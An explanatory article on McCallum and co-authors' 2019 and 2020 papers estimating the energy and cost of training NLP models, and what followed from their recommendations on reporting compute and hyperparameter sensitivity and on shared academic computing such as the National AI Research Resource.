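# Andrew McCallum and co-authors' recommendations on computing access and reporting in NLP research

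## What the 2019 paper measured and what it recommended

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of how computers handle human language, for example to translate it or answer questions. By the late 2010s, its best results came from neural networks, models that learn millions of numerical values from examples. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the electricity use, carbon emissions and financial cost of such models, and based policy recommendations on the estimates. They presented the paper in Florence in the summer of 2019, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

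All three worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Emma Strubell, the lead author, was a doctoral candidate and, by Strubell's own account, worked with McCallum in the university's Information Extraction and Synthesis Laboratory. Ananya Ganesh was finishing a master's degree and had been a research intern in the same laboratory since May 2018, according to Ganesh's curriculum vitae (2022). Andrew McCallum was a Distinguished Professor of computer science who had founded the university's Center for Data Science in 2015 and still directed it, according to the university's *McCallum Named 2018-19 Spotlight Scholar*.

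McCallum and his co-authors made three recommendations. Researchers who propose a model should report how long it takes to train and how sensitive it is to its hyperparameters, the settings its builders choose before training. Academic researchers should have equitable access to computing. Researchers should also prioritize hardware and algorithms that need less computation and energy.

Training is the process of repeatedly adjusting a model's values until its errors on a set of examples stop shrinking. Researchers usually train models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, which governs how large each adjustment is. Researchers rarely know the best settings beforehand, so they tune them by training the model with one group of settings, checking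 its score, and training it again with another. The simplest way to tune is a grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list, so three learning rates and four model sizes require training the model twelve times.

### The energy estimate

The authors studied four well-known models: the Transformer, built for machine translation; ELMo and BERT, which turn words into numerical representations that other systems can use; and GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator of 2019. They did not train any of them to completion. They ran each model's public code for up to a day, in most cases on a single Nvidia Titan X GPU, and repeatedly sampled how much power the GPU, the main processor and the memory drew. For the length of a full training run, and the number of chips it needed, they relied on figures that the models' developers or the chip maker Nvidia had reported. Then they combined the two:

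energy in kWh = 1.58 × hours × (processor watts + memory watts + number of GPUs × watts per GPU) ÷ 1,000

The 1.58 is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. It accounts for cooling and other overheads, and 1.58 was the world average for data centres in 2018. To convert energy to emissions, McCallum and his co-authors counted 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) for each kilowatt-hour, the average for US electricity.

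The developers of the larger Transformer, for example, trained it for 84 hours on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The hardware drew an estimated 1,515 watts, or about 127 kWh over that time. Multiplying by 1.58 gives 201 kWh, and multiplying that by 0.954 gives 192 pounds of CO2e. Renting the GPUs from Google would have cost between $289 and $981. The estimate for BERT was 1,438 pounds, less than the paper's figure of 1,984 pounds for one passenger's air travel between New York and San Francisco. The paper estimates a cost of $12,902 to $43,008 for GPT-2 but gives no carbon figure, because the model's developers used Google's TPU chips and Google had not published their power draw.

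These numbers are rough. The Transformer's hours come from P100 chips and its wattage from a Titan X, so the result is accurate only to the extent that the two draw similar power. The figure most newspapers reported, 626,155 pounds for an automated search over Transformer designs, rests on a further extrapolation that later work corrected. The most reliable part of the paper uses computing time taken from logs, so that time did not have to be extrapolated.

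### What it took to build LISA

The logs came from one of their own projects. Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018) had introduced a model called LISA in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*. LISA reads a sentence and works out who did what to whom. It also labels each word's part of speech, finds the verbs and other words that describe events, and maps the sentence's grammar. McCallum was a co-author, and the paper won a best-paper award at EMNLP, another large NLP conference. The team wrote only briefly about how it chose its settings, reporting that it had used "a small grid search" and trained models for at most four days on one Titan X GPU.

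The logs cover 172 days, during which the team ran 123 small grid searches totaling 4,789 training jobs. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which means it crashed. The longest ran for nine days, and the average was 52 hours. Altogether the jobs used 9,998 GPU-days, or about 27 years on a single GPU. The paper priced this at Google's rates for a P100 and compared it with two smaller tasks: training LISA once, and tuning it for a new dataset, which would take an estimated 24 jobs.

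| Task | Training jobs | GPU-hours | Cloud rental | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model once | 1 | 120 | $52–$175 | $5 |
| Tune it for a new dataset | 24 | 2,880 | $1,238–$4,205 | $118 |
| Develop it from scratch | 4,789 | 239,942 | $103,000–$350,000 | $9,870 |

Development therefore took about 2,000 times as much computing as one training run, and the carbon estimates differ by the same factor (78,468 pounds against 39). This somewhat overstates the gap, because the team needed more than one training run even for its final results. The 2018 paper gives scores for eight combinations of model, word representation and dataset. Compared with eight runs, development still took about 250 times as much computing. The figures also come from a single project, which won a prize and may have had more tuning than most. MIT Technology Review (2019) described the project as likely to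 be representative of work in the field, but nobody had comparable logs to check that against.

Later accounts of much larger models find the same gap between total computing and final training runs, though it is far narrower. Six years after the LISA figures, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, believed they were the first to publish the environmental cost of developing a large language model, rather than just training the released version. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, examined Olmo 3, a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Excluding the generation of synthetic training data, development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2%, so reporting only the final runs would understate the total about fivefold. The multiple is smaller than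 LISA's partly because the final runs are so large. Pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model alone took about a million GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used company finances to estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% of that spending at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year.

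All three recommendations, starting with the one on reporting, follow from this gap. A reader who knows only that LISA trains in a few days on one GPU will badly misjudge what it takes to adapt it, because, as Strubell told MIT Technology Review, "Training a single model is the minimum amount of work you can do." To budget for the rest, the reader needs to know how much the score changes with the model's settings. A model that works with almost any settings needs one training job, while one that is sensitive to them may need 24 or more.

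The cost of development also limits access. A graduate student can find $175 to train a model like LISA once, but very few can find the $350,000 needed to develop one. If nearly all the computing goes into repeated trials, a more efficient trial saves money thousands of times over, and a more efficient search method saves money by needing fewer trials.

### Buying against renting

To improve access to computing, McCallum and his co-authors argued that universities should pool their money in shared computing centres, paid for through funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation, rather than rent from cloud companies. A server with eight Nvidia 1080 Ti GPUs then cost about $20,000, or $2,500 per GPU. Developing LISA used an average of about 58 GPUs for 172 days, and buying 58 GPUs at that price would cost $145,000. They called this about half the price of renting on demand. It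 is 41% of the $350,000 on-demand price, or 44% once electricity is added.

McCallum and his co-authors did not compare the cost of buying hardware with their low estimate for renting it, $103,000. That estimate uses Google's price for interruptible GPUs, which was $0.43 an hour for a P100, against $1.46 on demand. At the interruptible price, buying the machines and powering them would have cost about $52,000 more than renting over the life of the project.

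Whether buying saves money therefore depends on how long the machines stay in use. The paper's electricity estimate works out at about 4 cents per GPU-hour. After that cost, an owner who would otherwise rent on demand saves roughly $1.42 an hour and recovers the $2,500 after about 73 days of continuous running. An owner who would otherwise rent interruptible GPUs saves only 39 cents an hour and needs about 268 days. LISA took 172 days, so a group that bought 58 GPUs for that project alone would have spent less than renting on demand would have cost, but more than renting interruptible GPUs. If other groups then used the machines for another hundred days or so, buying would be cheaper than either. The comparison supports sharing machines more than owning them, in line with what the authors proposed.

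The calculation leaves out two things that would move these dates, and both omissions make renting look cheaper than it was. First, the low price came with conditions. According to eWeek's *Google's Preemptible GPUs Provide Extra Performance at a Huge Discount* (June 2018), Google could take the GPU back at 30 seconds' notice, and nobody could keep one for more than 24 hours at a stretch. The average LISA job ran for 52 hours, so it would have had to save its progress and restart at least twice. Second, the rental figures cover only the GPU. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing*, which still lists the P100 at $1.46, states that customers pay extra for the host machine, whereas the $20,000 server includes its supporting hardware.

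Others make buying look cheaper. The calculation has no line for the staff who run the servers or for the room that houses them. It also assumes that 58 GPUs would have work at every hour of the 172 days, when research tends to come in bursts; a group with exactly 58 would queue at the peaks and waste capacity between them. (A pool with many users would suffer less from this.)

The cost comparison also mixes different GPUs. The team developed LISA on Titan X and M40 GPUs, but the paper uses the rental price of a P100 and proposes buying a server with 1080 Tis. The comparison works only if an hour on one does about as much as an hour on another, and the paper offers no measurement of that. The break-even estimate therefore can't be much more precise than two or three months against on-demand prices and most of a year against the cheapest prices.

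### The 2020 restatement

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2020) extended the argument beyond language to address AI researchers in general. It appeared at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, after Strubell had moved to Facebook AI Research. It kept the 2019 paper's energy estimates, prices and LISA case study, but its carbon figures were half as large.

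McCallum and his co-authors later revised their carbon estimates because of new information about Amazon, the largest cloud provider. In 2019 they had used the US average for carbon because a 2017 report put Amazon's energy mix close to the national one, with 17% from renewable sources. Newer reports put Amazon's renewable share at 50%, so they cut their conversion factor from 0.954 to 0.477 pounds per kWh, which lowered the large Transformer's estimate from 192 pounds to 96. On their own assumptions, this cut is slightly too large. The US average already included 17% renewable energy, so the non-renewable part must have emitted more than the average, or about 1.15 pounds per kWh if renewables count as zero. With 50% renewable energy, the factor would be about 0.57 and the Transformer's estimate about 116 pounds.

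They kept the PUE of 1.58. In a footnote, they acknowledged that many cloud providers reported averages below 1.2, but said they "split the difference" because GPUs and similar hardware can give off up to 66% more heat than ordinary processors. This is not very convincing, because a chip that gives off more heat also draws more power, which the measured wattage already includes, and the ratio of total energy to computing energy need not rise. Morrison and colleagues, writing in 2025 about newer GPU clusters, used PUEs of 1.2 and 1.12. A PUE of 1.2 would lower every energy and carbon estimate in both papers by about a quarter, but would not change the ratio between development and training.

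In the restatement, McCallum and his co-authors repeated the three recommendations and added a fourth, that researchers should pay attention to where their electricity comes from. The same training run can have very different emissions depending on the provider and the region. This applies to a university's own machines too, since they run on whatever the local grid supplies. Even Google, which bought enough renewable energy to match all its use, drew on other sources at times and places where renewable power was not available. McCallum and his co-authors pointed readers to an online calculator that estimates emissions by cloud provider and location, and urged them to publish the result along with the training time and sensitivity to hyperparameters that the 2019 paper had asked for.

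## Reporting training time and sensitivity to hyperparameters

Strubell and colleagues recommended that authors report training time, the computing resources needed, and sensitivity to hyperparameters for models that other people will retrain, for example on a new kind of text. Readers could then tell whether a model suits their hardware and weigh a gain in accuracy against the time and computing it requires.

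McCallum and his co-authors acknowledged that the field had no standard unit for training time or for sensitivity to hyperparameters. Training time depends on the chip, so they suggested counting the gigaflops (here, billions of calculations) a model needs before it converges, meaning further training no longer improves it. For sensitivity, they suggested the variance of a model's scores across the hyperparameter settings its developers had tried.

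Training time depends on the chip. A count of calculations does not, but it is an unreliable guide to training time because some models use a chip's speed better than others. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) compares the larger Transformer with the Evolved Transformer, a redesigned version that reaches the same accuracy with 36% fewer calculations. On eight P100 GPUs, the redesigned model took only about 9% less time to train, 3.2 days instead of 3.5. Somebody deciding whether they can afford to train a model therefore needs both the count and the hours on a named chip.

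Variance is a flawed measure of sensitivity because it depends on which settings the developers tried. A team that already knows roughly what works will search a narrow range and report a small variance, even though a newcomer with a different dataset may find the model much harder to tune.

### How unequal tuning distorts a comparison

Researchers usually show that a new model is good by comparing it with an older one, the baseline. McCallum and his co-authors also argued that a fuller account of tuning might reveal that researchers had spent more effort on their own model than on the baseline.

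An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose model A scores 70, 80 or 90 depending on its settings, and model B scores 79, 80 or 81. Somebody who picks settings at random is equally likely to get any of a model's three scores. After one trial, the expected score is 80 for both. After three trials, keeping the best, it is 86.7 for A and 80.7 for B. (Three trials of A can turn out in 27 equally likely ways. The best score is 90 in 19 of them, 80 in seven and 70 in one.)

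Suppose a researcher trains A once and calls it the baseline, then gives A a new name, trains it three times and publishes the best result. On average, the "new" model will beat the baseline by 6.7 points, although they are the same model. Doing the same with B gains only 0.7 points. Readers therefore need to know how many trials each model got, especially when the models are sensitive to hyperparameters.

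Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, turned this reasoning into a reporting method. Researchers who tune by random search end up with a list of scores, one per trial. From that list they can calculate the best score to expect after any number of trials n, up to the number they ran:

expected best score = the sum, over every score v, of v × [(share of trials scoring v or less)ⁿ − (share scoring less than v)ⁿ]

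The part in square brackets is the probability that the best of n trials is exactly v. For A's top score and three trials, it is 1 − (2/3)³, or 19/27. The calculation needs no extra training runs because it reuses scores that most researchers throw away. The expected best score rises steeply with n for a model that needs a lot of tuning and stays nearly flat for one that doesn't.

The expected best score is more useful than the variance that McCallum and his co-authors had suggested. Suppose a third model scores 60, 90 and 90 at its three settings. Its variance is three times A's, yet it is easier to tune: two trials give an expected best score of 86.7, against 84.4 for A. One bad setting raises the variance a lot, even though a second try will probably avoid it.

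Dodge and colleagues found that the amount of tuning could change which model performed better. They ran 50 random trials each of a simple statistical classifier and a neural network that graded the sentiment of sentences. The simple classifier had the higher expected score when the budget was fewer than 10 trials, and the network did when the budget was larger.

Dodge and colleagues also re-tuned four models from an earlier paper whose authors had proposed one of the four and used the rest as baselines. Matching the published accuracy took an expected two trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the proposed model. All four improved substantially with more tuning, and which model was most accurate depended on the number of trials. This is indirect evidence of the kind of uneven tuning McCallum and his co-authors had suspected. The original authors had not reported how they tuned, so Dodge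 and colleagues had to choose the range of settings themselves, and a different range would have given different numbers.

The method also assumes that each trial is an independent random draw, so it does not apply to tuning by hand or, strictly, to the grid searches used for LISA. Like variance, the curve depends on the range of settings searched. Dodge and colleagues conceded that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, because nobody can measure how much past experience has helped narrow the settings for a popular model.

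### The 626,155-pound estimate

The most famous number in the 2019 paper was wrong, which is a good argument for reporting. It concerned a neural architecture search, an automated process that trains many candidate designs to find a good one. In this search, David So and two colleagues at Google tried about 15,000 variations on the Transformer and arrived at the Evolved Transformer. They published the total number of training steps, 979 million, but not the energy used.

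Strubell and colleagues had to reconstruct the training time from the number of steps. At the larger Transformer's speed of 300,000 steps in 84 hours, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours on eight P100 GPUs. Using their energy formula, they estimated that this would emit 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of CO2e.

Patterson and colleagues, who included all three authors of the search, corrected the figure in two steps.

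| | 2019 estimate | With the model actually searched | On Google's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in each trial | Larger Transformer | Smaller Transformer, smaller batches | Smaller Transformer, smaller batches |
| Chip | P100 GPU | P100 GPU | Google TPU v2 |
| Chip-hours | 2.19 million | 117,480 | About 32,600 |
| Data-centre overhead (PUE) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| CO2e | 284 t | 15.2 t | 3.2 t |
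| 2019 figure too high by | – | 18.7 times | 88 times |

The correction for the model is needed because So's team saved money by comparing designs on a small stand-in task and scaling up only the winners. The stand-in used the smaller Transformer, which needs 2.3 times less computing per step. It also processed an eighth as much text per step, so one GPU could do the work of eight. Together, these differences give a factor of 18.7. The rest of the reduction comes from where the search ran. Google's chips did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as P100s, and its data centre had much lower energy overheads. The local electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so it made almost no difference.

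Only the factor of 18.7 is an error. McCallum and his co-authors set out to estimate the search's emissions on ordinary hardware in an average US data centre, and the corrected estimate is 15.2 tons. The factor of 88 compares their hypothetical data centre with Google's real one. Anyone can check the first correction from published training times, but the second relies on Google's own measurements, reported in a paper written mostly by Google employees.

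The 2019 paper also listed the same search as 32,623 hours on a single TPU, which was almost exactly right and hinted that the GPU estimate was wrong. For both figures to be correct, a TPU would have to be 67 times as fast as a P100, but Patterson and colleagues measured it at four to five times as fast. McCallum and his co-authors could not calculate emissions from the TPU figure, however, because they did not have the chip's power draw.

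For ordinary training of the larger Transformer, the 2019 estimate was too low rather than too high. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts per GPU, including a share of the power used by surrounding equipment, compared with the 2019 estimate of 189. The higher figure raises the energy for one training run from 201 kWh to 316 kWh.

### The "five cars" misreading

In a table of familiar comparisons, McCallum and his co-authors put the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds. The architecture search's emissions were five times that. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, write in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) that one of the 2019 authors posted the table on Twitter, where it spread widely, and that MIT Technology Review, Forbes and other outlets picked it up. By their account, readers came to believe that training any AI model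 emits as much as five cars.

In the same table, the estimated emissions from the search were about 3,000 times those from training the larger Transformer once. The press had mistaken the emissions of a rare and unusually large project for those of an ordinary one. Researchers run such a search once for a type of problem and then reuse the result, so its emissions do not recur each time somebody trains a model. The corrected estimate for the search in an average data centre is about a quarter of one car's lifetime emissions.

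The claim has lasted anyway. Luccioni and colleagues found it in 9 of the 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". By then the "five cars" figure was misleadingly low for the largest models. Google has reported about 1,248 tons for training its Gemma family of language models, more than four times that figure, and Meta has reported 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much.

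Patterson and colleagues concluded from the episode that developers should report more. The search's authors agreed that the details needed for a good estimate were scattered across several subsections of their paper and would be hard for outsiders to assemble. They supported the call to publish training time and the number of chips, partly because cheaper training lets more people take part. They also wanted developers to publish energy use and emissions. The TPU figure shows why reporting energy use matters, since McCallum and his co-authors had the computing time nearly right but still could not convert it into energy.

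Patterson and colleagues were less hopeful about reporting the computing used in development, noting that nobody outside a project can verify its claims about preliminary experiments. They suggested reporting the final run in enough detail to be checked and finding rules of thumb to estimate the rest. A reliable rule looks unlikely, though, because the ratio of total computing to computing for final runs was far higher for LISA than for the Olmo 3 language models.

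### Conference checklists

Few NLP papers reported training time or details of hyperparameter tuning when McCallum and his co-authors wrote. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from the 2018 EMNLP conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of their best hyperparameter values, but only 14% gave a running time, 10% the number of tuning trials and 8% the range of settings searched.

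Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist of what to report, and in 2020 the main NLP conferences adopted a version of it. Authors had to complete it to submit a paper, but they could answer "no". It covered computing infrastructure, average running time, model size, the number of tuning trials and the range of each hyperparameter.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Of the ten items they could compare with the 2018 sample, authors reported eight more often. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Dodge's team read the 2018 papers themselves, while the later figures come from authors' descriptions of their own work. At NeurIPS 2019, a machine-learning conference with a similar checklist, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed the claim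 for only 27.7% of submissions. Magnusson and colleagues also found almost no change from one conference to the next, so any gain from the checklist seems to have come at once and then stopped.

The conferences now use the Responsible NLP Checklist, which adds questions on ethics and data. Its compute question is whether authors reported their models' size, "the total computational budget (e.g., GPU hours)" and their computing infrastructure. This goes further than the 2019 recommendation in one respect, since a total budget should include failed experiments and tuning. But it combines three requests in one yes-or-no question, so an author who names a GPU but leaves out the hours may still tick "yes".

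The recommendation to report sensitivity to hyperparameters has been less successful. Dodge and colleagues had asked for the expected-best curve or something equivalent. The 2020 checklist reduced this to the number of trials, the ranges and summary statistics. The current version has one question about "hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values" and another about error bars and similar statistics. Authors can truthfully answer "yes" to both without telling readers how much tuning the model will need.

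### What NLP papers now report

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, provide the best evidence on hardware, because they examined the papers rather than the checklists. They used a language model to extract GPU details from 13,921 papers presented at three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025, and tested it against 400 hand-labelled papers. The share of papers that named an identifiable GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. These percentages count papers that used no GPUs of their own, such as those that only query a commercial model over the internet, so reporting among GPU users must be higher.

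Hardware details alone don't show training time, since eight GPUs could have run for an hour or a month. Chen and colleagues read the hardware passages of 240 papers that mentioned GPUs to see whether they could estimate actual use. Only 92 (38%) included any information about consumption, such as a duration or a number of runs, and the details were too varied to convert into GPU-hours. About half of all the papers named a GPU model, so if the same rate holds among them, roughly one paper in five includes any information about how much computing it used. That is not far above the 14% that reported a running time in 2018, though the samples and definitions differ.

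The checklists became public with EMNLP 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 of them and found many careless answers. Among main-track authors who answered "no" and had to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing.

Authors answered "yes" to the questions on experiments, which include the compute question, more often than to questions about risks or human participants. They also gave the fewest inadequate explanations for answering "no" to the experiment questions, and they contradicted themselves less often. In 50 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (2.8%), they answered "no" to a general question in the experiments section, such as whether they ran experiments at all, and then "yes" to a follow-up that depends on it. The rate was 9.5% for the section on data, code and models.

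In their abstract, Jinnath and Zhao put the rate of contradictions at 6% of all checklists, but in their results they report 15.5% for the main track (281 of 1,809 checklists) and 18.1% for the conference's secondary track. They don't explain the 6% figure, which is too low to be an average of the other two, so 15.5% is the better figure for the main track. Whichever rate is right, the contradictions are evidence of carelessness rather than missing information. Jinnath and Zhao did not test whether papers that claimed to report their computing budget had done so, and the audit by Chen and colleagues suggests that many had not.

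### Commercial developers

Academic authors have moved towards fuller reporting, but the companies that build the most widely used models have mostly moved the other way since 2022. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 and found that no developer directly reported energy use or emissions before 2019. The share of models with such reports peaked at 10% for those released in 2022, then fell as more developers turned to closed commercial products. In May 2025, 84% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, went through models whose developers had released neither environmental figures nor enough information for outsiders to estimate them.

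The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), also points to a decline in disclosure. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, nine of them about computing. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, but some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Several companies had first revealed such figures in 2024 because the index's researchers asked them to submit reports, so voluntary disclosure can start and stop quickly.

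The EU's AI Act now makes part of this compulsory. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must document the computing used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models and exempts open-source models that do not pose what the law calls systemic risk. It does not cover sensitivity to hyperparameters. Developers have to give regulators the documents only on request and need not publish them, so a researcher deciding whether to retrain a model may never see them.

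## Shared computing for academic researchers and the National AI Research Resource

Fuller reporting lets researchers see what a model costs to train, but it doesn't help them pay for it. Most of the models in the 2019 paper were developed outside universities, and McCallum and his co-authors attributed the field's recent gains in accuracy to industry's access to large-scale computing. They argued that leaving this kind of research to companies harms NLP research in three ways. It stifles creativity, because researchers with a good idea but no machines to test it on must work on something else. It deepens a "rich get richer" cycle, in which groups that already have funding win more because of what they achieved with it. And poorer groups have to rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they can't afford to build their own clusters.

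McCallum and his co-authors recommended pooling computing at the level of funders such as the National Science Foundation (NSF). They wrote that a government-funded academic cloud "would provide equitable access to all researchers."

Academics already shared large computers by then. The Texas Advanced Computing Center has run them for researchers since 2001, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) give usage figures for NSF's national computing resources going back to 2014. Researchers now request time on those resources through NSF's ACCESS programme, which approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. McCallum and his co-authors did not discuss these systems, so they did not explain why the existing ones fell short or how a new one would divide up its time.

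### What academics could train in 2024

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academic AI researchers what hardware they had. Fifty people at 35 institutions in several countries replied, about 60% of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and 41% said the cluster could not spread one job across several machines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs.

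The survey is small. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Still, one result is lopsided enough to matter: 85% had no budget for cloud computing. McCallum and his co-authors had expected groups that couldn't buy machines to end up renting them. Most of these researchers did neither, and made do with whatever their institution owned. (Price may be part of the reason. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of buying a server with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years.)

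They also estimated how long such hardware would take to train some well-known models. They timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied by the number of steps the original developers had used, without training any model to completion. Their main example was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the values a model learns. Its developers had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Training it on four A100s would take 41 days with the default software settings, or 18 with the best combination of known techniques, such as compiling the model's code for the chip and splitting its memory across GPUs. The estimates rise quickly for larger models in the same family.

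| Pythia model | Days on four A100s | Days on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 |

A fairly well-equipped academic could therefore train a billion-parameter model once, which is better than many had assumed, but developing a model usually takes more than one run. Olmo 3 used about 5.6 times as much computing in total as in its final runs. At that ratio, developing a model like Pythia-1B would occupy the same four GPUs for about 100 days, and only the better-off respondents could keep four GPUs even for weeks.

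### Whether computing buys influence

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether papers that used more computing had more influence, as one might expect if a lack of computing holds researchers back. They studied research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. From 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024, they identified 5,889 on these models (elsewhere they give the total as 6,517). They used a language model to extract each paper's hardware details and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

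The median paper used four GPUs, the same number as the typical respondent in the 2024 survey. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. A paper's GPU count correlated only modestly with its citations. The hardware's combined speed, measured in teraflops (trillions of calculations a second), correlated more strongly, which makes sense given how much GPUs differ in speed. Academic and company papers used broadly similar amounts of hardware. The one clear difference was that studies that trained a model from scratch, only 13% of the total, used significantly more GPUs than those that adapted or ran an existing one.

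Hao and colleagues also compared accepted papers with 613 that authors had withdrawn or reviewers had rejected at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences to publish its rejections. The unsuccessful papers used less computing on average, but the two distributions were very similar. This comparison only weakly supports their conclusion that greater GPU power translates into a higher likelihood of publishing in top venues.

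Only 16.5% of the papers gave a GPU count, so the correlations rest on a minority that may not be typical. Where Hao and colleagues had both a published figure and the author's own answer, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, often because they had left some experiments out of it. A famous laboratory may also attract both more money and more citations, regardless of how much its computers contribute. Even so, Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in NLP, where the top fifth of papers by GPU capability accounted for 84% to 90% of that capability but received only 27% to 32% of citations.

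Citation studies cannot test the claim about creativity, however, because they include only research that somebody carried out. Suppose ten groups have an idea that needs 64 GPUs, but only two have the machines. Those two test the idea, and the other eight write papers that need four GPUs. If all ten papers get 40 citations, the data will show no advantage from computing, even though eight groups, the kind McCallum and his co-authors were worried about, gave up the work they most wanted to do.

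Khandelwal and colleagues argue that controlled experiments to check why a model works would come sooner if more small groups could afford to train models. Their example is CLIP, a model that links images with text, which OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers initially credited its success to the way it compared images and text during training, but later controlled experiments showed that they had given this method too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues put the delay at three years. One example can't show how common such delays are. Comparing what researchers studied after narrowly winning or narrowly missing time on a shared machine would provide better evidence.

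There is evidence that money is concentrating, as in the "rich get richer" cycle, but not that computing is the reason. Allen and Taufer report that annual research spending at the 90th percentile of 57 surveyed US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the survey's latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. In the 2025 financial year, NSF spent about as much as before but made roughly 20% fewer new grants.

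### From a research cloud to an operations centre

The US programme closest to the 2019 proposal is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and educators access to computing, data and models. Its documented origins are separate from that proposal. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence did much to develop the idea, and the National Security Commission on AI recommended it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defined the resource but did not set it up. A federal task force then worked out how to build and run a "national research cloud" and published its plan in 2023.

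Supporters of NAIRR make the same argument as McCallum and his co-authors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who sponsors a bill to make NAIRR permanent, warned in June 2026 that advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This similarity is not evidence that the 2019 paper influenced the programme.

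NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 under President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. Other federal agencies and private partners contributed resources. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but it continued past that date. In September 2025 NSF invited proposals for a centre to take over operating the programme, and a year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years.

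The programme had connected just over 400 research teams and educators with resources after 18 months and, by Bruch's count, about 900 after two and a half years. NSF puts the number of research projects at over 800.

The award pays for people and services. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals, lists the work as running a web portal where researchers find and request resources, training and supporting users, bringing in datasets, and coordinating the organisations that supply the machines. San Diego may not use the money to buy or operate the hardware that researchers compute on, or to run competitions for new hardware. At the price Khandelwal and colleagues give for a server, $35 million would have bought at least 1,400 A100s.

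### Congress and the budget

Two bills, both called the CREATE AI Act, would give NAIRR a permanent legal basis. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's version by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that vote as the bill's latest action, so the full House had yet to take it up. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the other version in April 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, which had approved an earlier CREATE AI Act in the previous Congress. Obernolte was also working on a much broader draft that would combine a permanent NAIRR with limits on state AI laws. That might give NAIRR another route into law, but it would tie an uncontroversial programme to a very controversial proposal.

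The U.S. Senate's version of the *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year, but it authorizes no specific sum, so passing it would not by itself pay for any computing. A new office inside NSF would draw up the budget, and NAIRR would compete with NSF's other programmes for money.

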